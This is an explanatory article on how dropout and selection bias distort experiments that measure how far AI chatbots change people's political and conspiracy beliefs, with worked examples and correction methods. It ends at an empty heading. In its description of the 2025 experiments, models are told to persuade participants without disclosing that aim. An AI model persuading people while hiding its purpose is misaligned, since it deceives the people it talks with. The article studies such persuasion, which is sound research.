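# Attrition and selection bias in human studies of AI persuasiveness

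## How AI persuasion is measured and where participants are lost

Attrition and selection bias are two sources of error in research on people, and both arise when people are missing from the data. Attrition is the loss of participants' outcomes after they have been assigned to a group, because they quit, lost the connection or never came back. Selection bias is a broader term for error that arises when the people in the data differ from the people the conclusion is about in ways that affect the result. Both are a concern for studies of AI persuasiveness, which measure how much an AI model can change what people think or do. Most of these studies pay volunteers to talk with a chatbot and report their opinions before and after, and volunteers can be lost at any step.

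### A standard experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 large language models on 707 political issues. The researchers recruited UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and ended up with 76,977 recorded final opinions.

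Each participant saw one randomly chosen policy statement. One example was that the UK should reach zero carbon emissions by 2050, even if this made food, fuel and housing more expensive. Participants then answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second score and averaged the three, so that 100 meant full agreement and 0 full opposition. Participants also explained their opinion in a text box.

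Next the computer randomly assigned each participant to an arm, or experimental group. In the persuasion arm (in fact many arms, one for each model and style of argument), the model had instructions to persuade the participant to agree with the statement and not to disclose that aim. In the control arm, participants chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs, iPhones or office work, though some in the first experiment only read a short non-political text. Conversations could last from 2 to 10 turns. Participants needed to complete only two turns to collect a fixed fee, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again and read an explanation of the study's purpose.

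The persuasive effect is the average final opinion in the persuasion arm minus the average final opinion in the control arm. The control arm is needed because people's answers drift a little when they are asked the same question twice within half an hour, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Measuring each person's change from before to after would be simpler, but it would include this drift. Some people have second thoughts, some were careless with the slider the first time, and some guess what the researchers hope to see. Subtracting the control average removes the drift from the first two causes, which affect both arms. It removes less of the drift from guessing, because control participants chat about an unrelated topic, such as dogs, and have no reason to pretend to be convinced.

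On this measure, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 percentage points. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. To get the second figure, they trained a statistical model to predict persuasiveness from how a conversation was set up, then measured the effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Participants who initially disagreed with the statement moved further, by 15.2 points on average and 26.1 in the most persuasive conditions.

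Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team overlapping with the earlier one, used a similar design with newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* estimated AI's effect at 13.9 points, compared with the same sort of non-political chat. Better models may not explain the whole rise from 9.4 points, because the later study gave every model the instructions that had worked best in the earlier one and covered only ten issues.

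### Percentage points and standard deviations

A percentage point here is one point on the 0–100 scale. An effect of 9.4 means that the average opinion in the persuasion arm ended 9.4 points closer to full agreement than the control arm's average. It does not mean that 9.4 percent of people changed sides, since the same effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot. The unit is different in studies of behaviour. When the 2026 team let participants give away part of a £1 bonus, one percentage point was one penny.

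Other researchers report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread around their average, and a standardised effect is the difference between arms divided by it. If opinions on an issue had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 9.4 points would be 0.38 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would be 0.31. This unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies of AI against human persuaders and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. That result does not conflict with the 9.4-point effect, which was measured against no persuasion at all.

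Missing participants can distort standardised effects, because these divide the shift in opinion by the standard deviation of opinion in the sample. A study that attracts moderates and puts off people with strong views will have a smaller standard deviation, and so a larger standardised effect, even if opinions moved by the same number of points.

### Why random assignment works

Statisticians define the effect of a conversation by comparing two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the final opinion a participant would report after a persuasive conversation, and Y(0) is the final opinion the same participant would report after the control chat. The effect on that participant is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each participant has only one of the two conversations, but researchers can estimate its average over everyone in the experiment, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

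They can do so because of random assignment. A coin toss takes no account of age, party or stubbornness, so the people who land in the persuasion arm have, on average, the same Y(1) and the same Y(0) as the people who land in the control arm. The recorded opinions in the persuasion arm therefore give a fair picture of everybody's Y(1), and those in the control arm a fair picture of everybody's Y(0). With Y for the recorded opinion:

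E[Y in the persuasion arm] − E[Y in the control arm] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

In a small experiment, chance can still put more stubborn people in one arm than in the other. The margin of error allows for this and shrinks as the number of participants grows. For an unbiased comparison, researchers don't need to know who the participants are or why they hold their views, which is a large part of why people trust randomised experiments, but they do need an outcome from every person assigned.

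*Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) shows the problem in a table of what researchers observe. They see one of the two potential outcomes for each person who stays and neither for each person who leaves. The example below illustrates this with invented scores for six participants.

| Participant | Arm | Y(1) | Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persuasion | 70 | ? |
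| B | Persuasion | 55 | ? |
| C | Control | ? | 40 |
| D | Control | ? | 60 |
| E | Persuasion, quit | ? | ? |
| F | Control, quit | ? | ? |

The four recorded scores give an effect of 62.5 − 50 = 12.5 points. Suppose E left because the lecturing was irritating and would have answered 25, while F left because of a failed internet connection and would have answered 50. With all six scores, both averages are 50 and the effect is zero, so the missing scores produced the 12.5 points even though the coin toss was fair. Real experiments lose much less than a third of their participants, so the possible error is smaller, but it arises in the same way.

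### From invitation to follow-up

Participants go through invitation, joining, screening, random assignment, the conversation, the final questions and, in some studies, a follow-up survey. How losing participants affects the result depends mostly on whether they leave before or after random assignment.

Most adults are never invited to these studies because they don't belong to an online panel, the pool of members that a company like Prolific keeps. Some who are invited choose not to take part. The consent form that Hackenburg and colleagues used told people that they might talk with an AI model, which may have put off anyone who dislikes the idea. As a screening test, participants then had to write a few sentences on the one thing they would change about the world. An AI model graded each answer as coherent or incoherent, and people who failed could not take part. The model's instructions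 listed "i like to buy cars" as a failing answer.

These losses don't bias the comparison between the arms, because they all happened before random assignment and so the persuasion and control arms lack the same kinds of people. They do change whom the estimate describes. The 9.4-point effect was measured among UK panel members who were willing to join, knew that they might talk with an AI model and could write a coherent paragraph when asked. Some of them are also counted more than once, since the 76,977 opinions came from 42,357 people. The 2026 team acknowledges similar limits in its own sample, where many participants took part in several sessions, and notes that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

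An experiment has internal validity if its comparison is sound, and external validity if its results hold beyond the people studied. *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021) attributes external validity to random sampling from a population, which decides who enters the experiment, and internal validity to random assignment, which decides which arm they enter. Hackenburg and colleagues used only random assignment, and they describe their participants as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit.

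Losing a participant after random assignment can change whom the estimate describes, and it can also make the comparison itself wrong, as losing participant E did. In the 2025 experiments, 1.7 to 3.5 percent of participants, depending on the experiment and the conversation, dropped out between assignment and giving a final opinion. The total of 76,977 excludes them. The supplement's assignment tables add up to 79,479 for the same conversations, so 2,502 final opinions, or 3.1 percent, are missing.

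The losses also differed between arms. In the second experiment, 1.5 percent of the control arm was lost, compared with 4.9 percent of the people assigned to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This is differential attrition, a term that also covers differences in the kind of people lost. If the persuasion arm loses people who are annoyed and the control arm loses people who are bored, the arms no longer match, even if each loses the same number. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2022) separates two quantities that researchers might want to estimate when people drop out: the average effect for the people who responded, and the average effect for everyone who entered the study. Simply comparing the recorded opinions can misestimate both.

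The last loss comes weeks or months later, when researchers invite participants back to see whether the effect has lasted. This loss can be far larger than the earlier ones. When the 2026 team invited its participants back that September, 2,782 of the 4,055 people in its opinion studies rated their attitudes again. The missing 31 percent is about ten times the share that the 2025 experiments lost within a session.

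Online studies are especially prone to losing participants after assignment because, as Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010) explain in *The Online Laboratory*, participants can inspect the treatment before deciding whether to take part in it. They advise researchers to record everyone who arrives, and to begin with a phase that is the same for all arms and gets people invested in the study, such as a tedious but well-paid typing task. People who are going to quit then tend to do so before assignment. The rating questions and text box that participants in the 2025 experiments completed before assignment may have had a little of this effect. The method protects the comparison between arms, but it does so by narrowing the group of people to whom the comparison applies.

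### Four events that look alike

"Dropout" can mean several things that need different remedies. One is attrition, as when a participant closes the browser halfway through the conversation and gives no final opinion.

In post-assignment exclusion, researchers delete the answers of participants who answered every question but typed nonsense or failed an attention check. This can bias the comparison between arms just as attrition can. For example, long messages about tax policy may tire people more than a chat about cats does, so most of the deletions fall in one arm. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* notes that people excluded after allocation are unlikely to be representative of all participants. Screening for nonsense before assignment, as the 2025 team did with its writing test, does not bias the comparison. Unlike answers lost to attrition,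 deleted answers still exist, so researchers can restore them to the analysis.

A participant assigned to the persuasion arm may send two one-word replies, read almost nothing and still answer the final questions. This person has barely received the treatment, but their outcome data are complete. Researchers then have to choose between estimating the effect of being assigned to a persuasive conversation (intention-to-treat analysis) and the effect of having one (per-protocol analysis).

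Self-selection happens before any of this, when people decide whether to sign up for the study. It leaves no missing records in the dataset, because people who don't sign up never enter it.

In medicine, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, sets out a 30-item checklist and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* covered 133 trials in six leading journals and found that reporting was far better after randomisation than before it. All of the trials gave the number of people randomised, but only just over half gave the number excluded during recruitment and eligibility checks.

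## Quitting during the conversation

Random assignment makes the arms alike, on average, at the start. Some participants then leave during the conversation, and they have more reason to leave when a model contradicts them for ten minutes than when it chats with them about dogs. Researchers can compare only the people who remain in each arm.

### What the recorded difference measures

As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are a participant's final opinions after a persuasive conversation and after the control chat. If some people leave, the difference between the arms no longer estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone. It estimates this instead:

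E[Y(1) | stayed under persuasion] − E[Y(0) | stayed under control]

The vertical bar means "among people who". The two averages cover different groups of people. Someone who would finish a chat about dogs but quit an argument about immigration counts in the control average if randomly assigned to the chat about dogs, and in neither average if assigned to the argument.

To see what this does to the estimate, add and subtract one quantity: the control-chat opinion of the people who would sit through the persuasion. The difference then splits into two parts:

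E[Y(1) − Y(0) | stayed under persuasion]
+ { E[Y(0) | stayed under persuasion] − E[Y(0) | stayed under control] }

The top line is a real effect, but only on people who would finish the persuasive conversation. The bottom line is the difference between what the two groups would have thought without that conversation, so it is not an effect of persuasion.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of people would move 10 points towards the model's position and 20 percent would not move at all, so the true average effect is 8 points. Suppose also that both kinds of people would report the same average opinion after a control chat. If half of the unmovable people in the persuasion arm quit and nobody quits the control arm, 90 of every 100 people who started the persuasion arm are left. Of those 90, 80 moved 10 points, so the average movement is 800 ÷ 90, or 8.9 points.

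If a random 10 percent of the control arm also quits, both arms have lost exactly 10 percent, but the estimate is still 8.9, because the people who left the control arm were typical of it and its average doesn't change. A researcher who checked only the attrition rates would miss the bias. Conversely, if a server fault removes a random 10 percent of the persuasion arm and nobody else leaves, the rates are unequal but the estimate is a correct 8.

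The estimate of 8.9 points is correct for the people who would finish the persuasive conversation. If the unmovable people were also more hostile to begin with, the estimate would not be correct even for that group. Suppose the unmovable people would report 40 after a control chat, while everyone else would report 55. The full control arm then averages 52, and the persuasion arm averages 62.2 after half of the unmovable people quit. The estimate is 10.2 points, which is more than the conversation moves anyone.

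Researchers can correct part of this bias because they asked for everyone's opinion beforehand. If they compare changes in opinion, or adjust for the earlier opinion in a regression, the estimate in this example goes back to 8.9. Most of the experiments below do one or the other. The remaining 0.9 of bias is harder to remove, because researchers can't find out exactly how far a conversation would have moved people by asking them questions in advance.

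The size of that remaining error follows from a short formula. The true average effect is a weighted average of the effect on stayers and the effect on leavers, so:

overstatement = share who left × (effect on stayers − effect on leavers)

In the example, the overstatement is 0.10 × (8.9 − 0), or 0.9 points. Suppose instead that an experiment reports an effect of 10 points and the truth is 8. If 3 percent of the persuasion arm left, their leaving explains the gap only if the conversation would have pushed them about 57 points away from the model's position, which is hard to believe. If 15 percent left, a push of about 3 points away would be enough. The overstatement can also be negative. If the people who leave are those who were about to be convinced and found that unpleasant, the recorded effect is too small.

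### Why conversations lose people unevenly

A conversation usually takes more time and work than the conditions researchers compare it with. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran an experiment in August 2025 with 12,988 people from Prolific. Some talked with one of four chatbots about the minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants. Others watched a short video of a human advocate or received a placebo, which for most was a 30-second video unrelated to politics. Only the chat required typing. In a typical conversation, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614.

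Final opinions were missing for 1.4 to 2.0 percent of the people in the chatbot arms, depending on the model, compared with 0.42 percent of those who saw the human advocate and 0.25 percent of the placebo group. The chatbot figures might have been higher if participants had been required to finish an argument before reaching the final questions. Instead, they could move on after 30 seconds, and the survey moved them on automatically after 500 seconds.

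Losses were similarly low before researchers began studying conversations. In an experiment from the spring of 2024, close to 26,000 Americans either read one political message of about 200 words or served as controls, and 0.52 percent dropped out after assignment. Dropout was highest, at 2.17 percent, among those who read the smallest language model's messages, which were often incoherent. So some people do quit when the text is bad, but most finish a single message because it is short.

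*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) directly compared reading with conversing. In the second of its two studies, American adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, averaging 81. One arm then had a three-round conversation with GPT-5.2, which argued against the theory using evidence. Another arm read a single message from the same model, tailored to the reasons the participant had given. The control arm had a three-round chat about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversation arm lost 5.08 percent of its participants, the single-message arm 0.82 percent and the control arm 2.40 percent.

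Some of this attrition came from a technical fault. Each time a participant sends a message, the survey software requests a reply from the AI company's servers, and sometimes the request fails. For eight of the 26 people who left, the first request had failed, so they received no message from the AI. Five were in the persuasive conversation and three in the control chat. The published counts imply that four people in the single-message arm had the same fault but all finished the study, presumably because they could click through to the next page. A random fault like this does not by itself select for persuadable or stubborn people, but it raises attrition in the chat arms and hides losses that have other causes.

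Excluding people whose first request failed, the quitting rates were 3.72 percent in the persuasive conversation, 0.83 percent for the single message and 0.98 percent in the control chat. Both chats had three rounds, so the number of rounds cannot explain why the rate was almost four times as high in the persuasive one. Disagreement might explain it, because the model contradicted something the participant believed throughout the persuasive conversation, while participants in the control chat discussed firefighters and had no belief to defend. A debunking message may also be harder to read than a friendly question. The comparison rests on very few people, since 13 left the persuasive conversation and 2 left the control chat.

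A more demanding control chat can close the gap. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues used AI models to argue with Republicans who believed fraud had changed the result of the 2020 presidential election. The control participants in their second study also talked about cats and dogs, but the model had instructions to find out which animal they preferred and argue hard for the other one. The control chat lost 14.9 percent of its participants, compared with 14.1 percent for the conversation that used evidence about the election and 12.4 percent for one in which the model contradicted people without giving reasons.

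Different sorts of people may have left even though the rates were similar. Someone who quits an argument about a stolen election is probably angrier, and less likely to change their mind, than someone who quits an argument about cats.

The first study by Hopkins and colleagues gives some idea of how much the chat format contributes to attrition. The researchers presented three kinds of argument either in a chat window or on ordinary survey pages. Attrition in the chat window ranged from 6.9 percent for bare contradiction to 15.1 percent for evidence, compared with 3.6 to 7.1 percent on the survey pages. If disagreement alone made people quit, the two chat figures should be closer, because the model disagreed with the participant in both cases. Evidence may have led more people to quit because it takes longer to read or because it is harder to dismiss, and these data cannot separate the two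 explanations.

Every arm of the second study lost more than twice the share of participants that any arm lost in the experiments by Chen and colleagues or Costello and colleagues. The participants in *Dialogues on Democracy* came from Lucid, a different recruitment company, which may explain part of the difference.

People also quit before the conversation starts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recorded the last page each participant submitted before quitting. The British participants all talked with the same persuasive chatbot, and the arms differed only in what participants learned about it beforehand. One arm got no label, one got a notice that the chatbot was an AI, and one got that notice and the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion.

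Of the 122 people who left after first seeing the policy, 67 submitted nothing beyond the opening questions about it. They left before any notice appeared, at about the point where the survey introduced the chat. Another 23 left between the instructions and the end of the chat, and 32 left during the final questions. If the computer had assigned the arms just before showing the notices, the 67 would have counted as harmless losses before assignment.

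Few people quit because of the notices themselves. Of the 1,025 people who reached one, five quit while it was on the screen and ten more quit before the chat began. Ten of those fifteen had learned the chatbot's purpose, and five had learned only that it was an AI. These numbers are too small to show whether learning the purpose made people more likely to quit.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) also warned some participants before a persuasive conversation, this time in the United States. In their first study, the warned group lost 0.9 percent of its participants and the unwarned group lost 1.2 percent. In their second study, the unwarned group lost 7.9 percent, the group given a general warning about AI persuasion lost 10.3 percent, and the group also told which side the model would take lost 11.6 percent.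 The overall loss was about ten times as high as in the first study, although both studies recruited through CloudResearch. The second study used a different model and a wider range of political questions, but the results don't show whether either caused the higher loss.

### Attrition rates by arm

The table puts these figures together with those from the 2025 British experiments. All percentages are shares of participants with no final opinion.

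| Experiment | Persuasive AI conversation | Comparison arms |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, Study 1 | 1.4–4.1% (eight versions) | None |
| Costello and colleagues, Study 2 | 5.1% | 0.8% single AI message; 2.4% chat on another subject |
| The same, failed requests removed | 3.7% | 0.8% single AI message; 1.0% chat on another subject |
| Chen and colleagues, Study 1 | 1.4–2.0% (four models) | 0.42% human video; 0.25% placebo |
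| Chen and colleagues, Study 2 | 2.7–3.2% (four models) | Placebo rate not listed |
| Hopkins and colleagues, Study 1 | 6.9–15.1% (three kinds of argument) | 3.6–7.1% same kinds of argument on survey pages |
| Hopkins and colleagues, Study 2 | 12.4–14.1% (two kinds of argument) | 14.9% argument about cats and dogs |
| Orchinik and Rand, Study 1 | 1.2% unwarned; 0.9% warned | None |
| Orchinik and Rand, Study 2 | 7.9% unwarned; 10.3% and 11.6% warned | None |
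| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 6.3% no notice; 8.2% AI notice; 8.1% AI notice and purpose | None |
| British policy experiments of 2025, second experiment | 4.9% (GPT-4.5) | 1.5% non-political chat |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because research teams start counting at different points. Costello and colleagues counted only people who had begun the conversation or message. In their first study, the computer assigned the arms before participants described their conspiracy theory, and the reported overall attrition of 2.9 percent leaves out some of the people who quit between assignment and that point. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr started counting at the policy page and got an overall rate of 7.5 percent. The rate would have been about 3.5 percent if they had started counting when the notices appeared.

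Some papers do not compare attrition between the treatment and control groups. For their second study, Chen and colleagues report almost identical levels of missing opinions across the four chatbots but give no figure for the placebo video. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, report that 4.0 percent of participants in one study and 2.9 percent in another left after assignment, with no evidence of differences between AI models or persuasion strategies. This is useful for ranking models and strategies, but the headline result is that persuasive conversations made people up to 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a neutral AI chat did. Judging whether attrition biased that result requires the rate in the neutral chat.

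In the first study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, and about 1.6 percent of chatbot participants gave no final opinion. If the conversation would have had no effect on any of them, the formula gives an overstatement of 0.3 points. Attrition also cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 came out as the most persuasive of the four models. It lost the most participants, but only about 0.6 percentage points more than the others, and its persuasive effect on immigration was 3.6 points larger than Grok 4's.

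Attrition was higher in *Just the Facts*, and Costello and colleagues tested how much it could affect the result. The persuasive conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the control chat. When the researchers replaced each missing final belief with the one the person had reported before the conversation, the reduction was 12.5 points. The formula gives almost the same answer because it also assumes that people who left the conversation did not change their beliefs.

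Attrition can more easily change the result of a comparison between two persuasive treatments, because the differences are smaller. In the same study, the conversation was 2.8 points more persuasive than the single message, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The conversation also lost participants at six times the rate. Filling in assumed values for the 21 people whose beliefs were missing reduced the difference by about a fifth, to 2.2 points.

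The same goes for small effects in studies that lost many participants. In their second study, Hopkins and colleagues found that the evidence-based conversation lowered belief in election fraud by 3.6 points relative to the argument about pets. When they filled in the missing answers in the same way, the effect fell to 2.9 points and was only just statistically significant.

### Testing for differential attrition

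Researchers usually compare the quitting rates in each arm. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, 26 of 929 people (2.8 percent) left. If the arm made no difference, we would expect about 10 people to leave the persuasive conversation, 10 the single-message arm and 6 the control chat. The actual numbers were 18, 3 and 5. A chi-squared test squares the gap between each actual and expected number, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results for both leavers and stayers. The total was 12.2. Chance alone would produce a total at least that large about twice in a thousand studies (p = 0.002), so Costello and colleagues concluded that attrition differed between the arms. Other teams test much the same thing with a logistic regression, which uses each person's arm to predict whether they left.

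Dropout rates don't show what kinds of people left, so researchers also look at what participants reported before the conversation, such as their age, party and original opinion. They can compare leavers with stayers, or compare stayers across arms. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did the latter. Among people who finished, average support for the policy before the chat was 51.3 in the arm without a notice, 49.6 in the arm with the AI notice and 49.3 in the arm whose participants also learned the chatbot's purpose. The arms did not differ significantly on this or on any of the seven other traits checked.

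The balance tables in the first study by Chen and colleagues cover all 12,988 participants, including those with no final opinion. They therefore show that random assignment worked, but they cannot show whether the people who left differed from those who stayed.

Comparing all leavers with all stayers can also hide a problem. Imagine that people who distrust AI quit the persuasive conversation, while people who like AI quit the control chat because it bores them. Pooled together, the leavers look average, and the rates may match too. To catch this, researchers add an interaction to the regression:

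log-odds of leaving = α + β × arm + γ × trait + δ × (arm × trait)

The log-odds are a rescaled probability. Arm is 1 for persuasion and 0 for control. If the trait is trust in AI, γ measures how strongly trust predicts leaving the control arm, and δ measures how much that relationship differs in the persuasion arm. If δ is far from zero, different kinds of people are leaving the two arms. With several traits, researchers test all the δ coefficients together, because testing them one at a time would eventually produce a difference by chance.

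Trust in AI is a good trait to test because it is related to how far people move. Costello and colleagues pooled their second study with two earlier experiments and found that the persuasive effect grew by 2.1 points for each step up a seven-point trust scale. If the people who left the persuasive conversation were on average a full standard deviation (about 1.6 steps) less trusting than everyone else, they would have moved roughly 3.4 points less. Since they made up 5 percent of the arm, losing them would have inflated the estimate by less than 0.2 points. Distrust of AI alone is therefore not much of a threat to that result. Irritation with the conversation itself could matter more, but researchers can't measure it beforehand.

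Passing one of these tests means little if the study is small. If the true quitting rate is 5 percent under control and 10 percent under persuasion, an experiment with 100 people per arm will lose on average five people from one arm and ten from the other. Chance can easily produce a difference that size, so a standard test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times in five would require about 430 people per arm. Tests on traits and interactions need even more, because they divide the few people who quit into smaller groups.

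The first study in *Just the Facts* had eight versions of the persuasive conversation and lost 38 of 1,328 people. Attrition ranged from 1.4 to 4.1 percent across versions, and a test for differences between them gave p = 0.77. Costello and colleagues concluded from this that differential attrition was not a concern. Their conclusion is probably right, but the test is weak evidence for it. Most versions started with 130 to 140 people and lost two to five. If one of these had a true attrition rate of 6 percent and the main version, with 345 people, had a rate of 3 percent, a comparison of the two would have missed the difference about three times in four. The low overall attrition is better evidence. Losing 3 percent of participants could not change an 11-point effect much unless those who left would have reacted in extreme ways.

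Rauchfleisch and Jungherr lost 6.3 percent of the people who got no notice and 8.1 percent of those who learned the chatbot's purpose, and concluded from a non-significant test (p = 0.39) that there was no evidence the notices increased attrition. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between those two arms shows the uncertainty more clearly, running from about 1 percentage point less attrition with the notice to about 5 points more. For their main outcome they used a stricter method, an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in persuasion would be too small to matter, and then showed that the effect of the AI notice alone was within that margin. The same method would work for attrition, and it would prevent a small study from treating a lack of data as a sign that attrition was unaffected.

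Very large studies have the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference in quitting can be statistically significant. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, quitting rates for the chatbots and placebo differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. With thousands of people in each group, that difference was very unlikely to be chance, but it was far too small to change any conclusion about persuasion. In the 2024 experiment with single messages, a test across all the arms was significant (p = 0.011), mainly because eight people quit when shown the smallest model's incoherent messages.

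In Orchinik and Rand's second study, the group told which side the model would take lost 3.7 percentage points more of its participants than the unwarned group (p = 0.064). The researchers described this evidence of differential attrition as limited. When they repeated their main analysis without the informed group, the estimated reduction in persuasion from a warning across both studies fell from 48.1 percent to 45.9 percent.

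That check is sensible, but it removes only the group with the worst losses. The group given the general warning stayed in the analysis, and it had lost 10.3 percent of its participants, compared with 7.9 percent in the unwarned group. The warnings in that study reduced attitude change by 3.2 to 3.5 points, so a modest difference between the people who left each group could noticeably alter the result. The warning could look weaker than it is if the people who took it most seriously quit, leaving participants who were easier to persuade, or stronger if it drove out people who would have been persuaded regardless. The first study is less vulnerable to this bias because it lost only 21 people after assignment, and it still found that the warning reduced persuasion.

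## Estimating the effect when outcomes are missing

A test for differential attrition can show that a comparison may be biased, but not how the missing people would have answered. To estimate the effect, researchers have to make assumptions about these people, and methods differ mainly in how strong those assumptions are.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to compare several methods on the same data. The team, which overlaps with that of *Just the Facts*, ran one experiment in July 2024, days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and another in September 2025, about a week after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated. Participants wrote their thoughts about the shooting, an AI model summarised them, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they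 were that the summary was true.

The computer then assigned half of them to a conversation of at least five rounds in which a Google Gemini model argued against conspiracy theories about the shooting. A quarter debated with the same model whether cats or dogs make better companions, and a quarter read a list of 15 facts about the shooting. The main analysis covers only people whose written answers suggested that they believed in a conspiracy. They wrote those answers before assignment, so selecting people this way does not bias the comparison.

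In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking conversation, 3 quit the pets debate and nobody quit the fact list. Believers made up 24 of those who quit the debunking conversation and all 3 of those who quit the pets debate, so the researchers had final ratings from 211 of the 235 believers in the debunking arm (89.8 percent), 128 of the 131 in the pets arm (97.7 percent) and all 96 in the fact-list arm.

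### Leaving the missing people out

In a complete-case analysis, researchers drop everyone who gave no final opinion and compare the rest. In this analysis, believers in the debunking arm ended 9.13 points less confident in their conspiracy theory than those in the pets arm.

*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) explains that comparing the observed opinions in the two arms is unbiased if, within each arm, whether an opinion is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. Opinions lost to a random server fault meet this condition, but those lost because the model annoyed people into quitting probably do not. The comparison is also unbiased if the errors in the two arms cancel out, but researchers have no reason to expect that.

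Researchers can make a weaker assumption if they adjust for what participants said beforehand. Whether someone stays in the study may then depend on earlier opinion, age or party, as long as it is unrelated to final opinion among people in the same arm who are alike in those respects. Statisticians call this "missing at random", although the people who go missing may be far from a random selection. Researchers cannot confirm the assumption from the recorded data, because it concerns the missing answers.

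### Carrying the earlier opinion forward

Carry-forward imputation fills each missing final opinion with the opinion the person gave before treatment. Costello and colleagues used this method for their main results, as did *Just the Facts*. The method keeps everyone in the analysis and assumes that people who left did not change their minds.

In the Trump experiment, the estimated reduction relative to the pets debate was 9.13 points without carry-forward and 6.95 with it. Carry-forward does not explain the whole difference, because the 6.95 figure was also adjusted for earlier belief. Relative to the fact list, the estimate rose from 4.58 points to 5.60, although counting people who left the debunking arm as unchanged should make it smaller. Chance differences between the arms would explain both changes if the pets arm began with slightly stronger beliefs than the debunking arm and the fact-list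 arm with slightly weaker ones.

The effect of carry-forward is clearer when the two comparison arms are pooled. When the researchers left out the people who had quit, the reduction was 7.45 points, adjusted for earlier belief. Averaging the two carry-forward estimates, weighted by the size of the comparison arms, gives about 6.4 points, so carry-forward lowered the estimate by roughly one point.

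Carry-forward is usually cautious, because it assumes that the people who quit, who are the most likely to have resisted persuasion, did not change their minds at all. But some of them may have moved in the opposite direction. If the 24 believers who quit the debunking conversation had become 10 points more convinced of the conspiracy, carry-forward would overstate the average reduction in belief by about one point.

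Carrying forward each dropout's first answer can also exaggerate an effect when the control arm loses more people. Suppose belief falls by 10 points among people who finish a persuasive conversation and by 4 points among people who finish the control chat, perhaps because some reconsider an exaggerated first answer. If the people who quit would have changed by the same amounts, the true effect is 6 points. But if the persuasion arm loses 2 percent of its participants and the control arm loses 20 percent, the average falls after carry-forward are 9.8 and 3.2 points, and the estimated effect is 6.6 points.

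Carry-forward can also bias studies of protection against persuasion. In Orchinik and Rand's study, participants who were warned about AI persuasion dropped out at a higher rate than those who were not. Carry-forward would count every warned participant who left as unpersuaded, which could make the warning look more protective than it was. Whether a low estimate is cautious also depends on its purpose. Underestimating the effect is the safer mistake for a team that claims its chatbot can correct false beliefs, but the more dangerous one for a company checking that its model is not too persuasive to release.

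The method also requires an earlier answer to the same question, so it cannot be used in a study that counts petition signatures, where there is no earlier signature to carry forward. It also makes the margin of error too small, because the statistical software treats each guess as an answer the participant gave.

### Weighting the people who stayed

Inverse-probability weighting uses people who stayed to represent similar people who left. Researchers estimate each participant's probability of staying from their arm and what they said before treatment. They then give each person who stayed a weight of one divided by that probability.

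Suppose a persuasion arm starts with 100 people who trust AI and 100 who distrust it, and 95 of the trusting people and 75 of the distrusting people finish the conversation. The trusting finishers move 12 points on average and the distrusting finishers move 4. The average over all 170 finishers is about 8.5 points, which is too high because more of the distrusting people dropped out. Weighting each trusting finisher by 100/95 and each distrusting finisher by 100/75 makes the two groups count equally again, and the average becomes 8. Researchers would weight the control arm the same way, using its own completion rates.

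The correction is right if the distrusting people who left would have moved as far as the distrusting people who stayed. If the 25 who left would not have moved at all, the distrusting group would have averaged 3 points and the whole arm 7.5, but the weighted estimate would still be 8. Weighting makes the same "missing at random" assumption as regression adjustment, so it does not correct for dropout caused by irritation that arises during the conversation.

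Weighting also requires that people similar to those who dropped out stayed in the study. Costello and colleagues used weighting for surveys they ran one to two months later, with eight belief ratings and five personal characteristics as predictors of who would return. None of the 27 believers who had quit the Trump experiment came back, so the researchers had to represent them with people who had finished the first session. They listed this as a limitation.

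### Worst-case bounds

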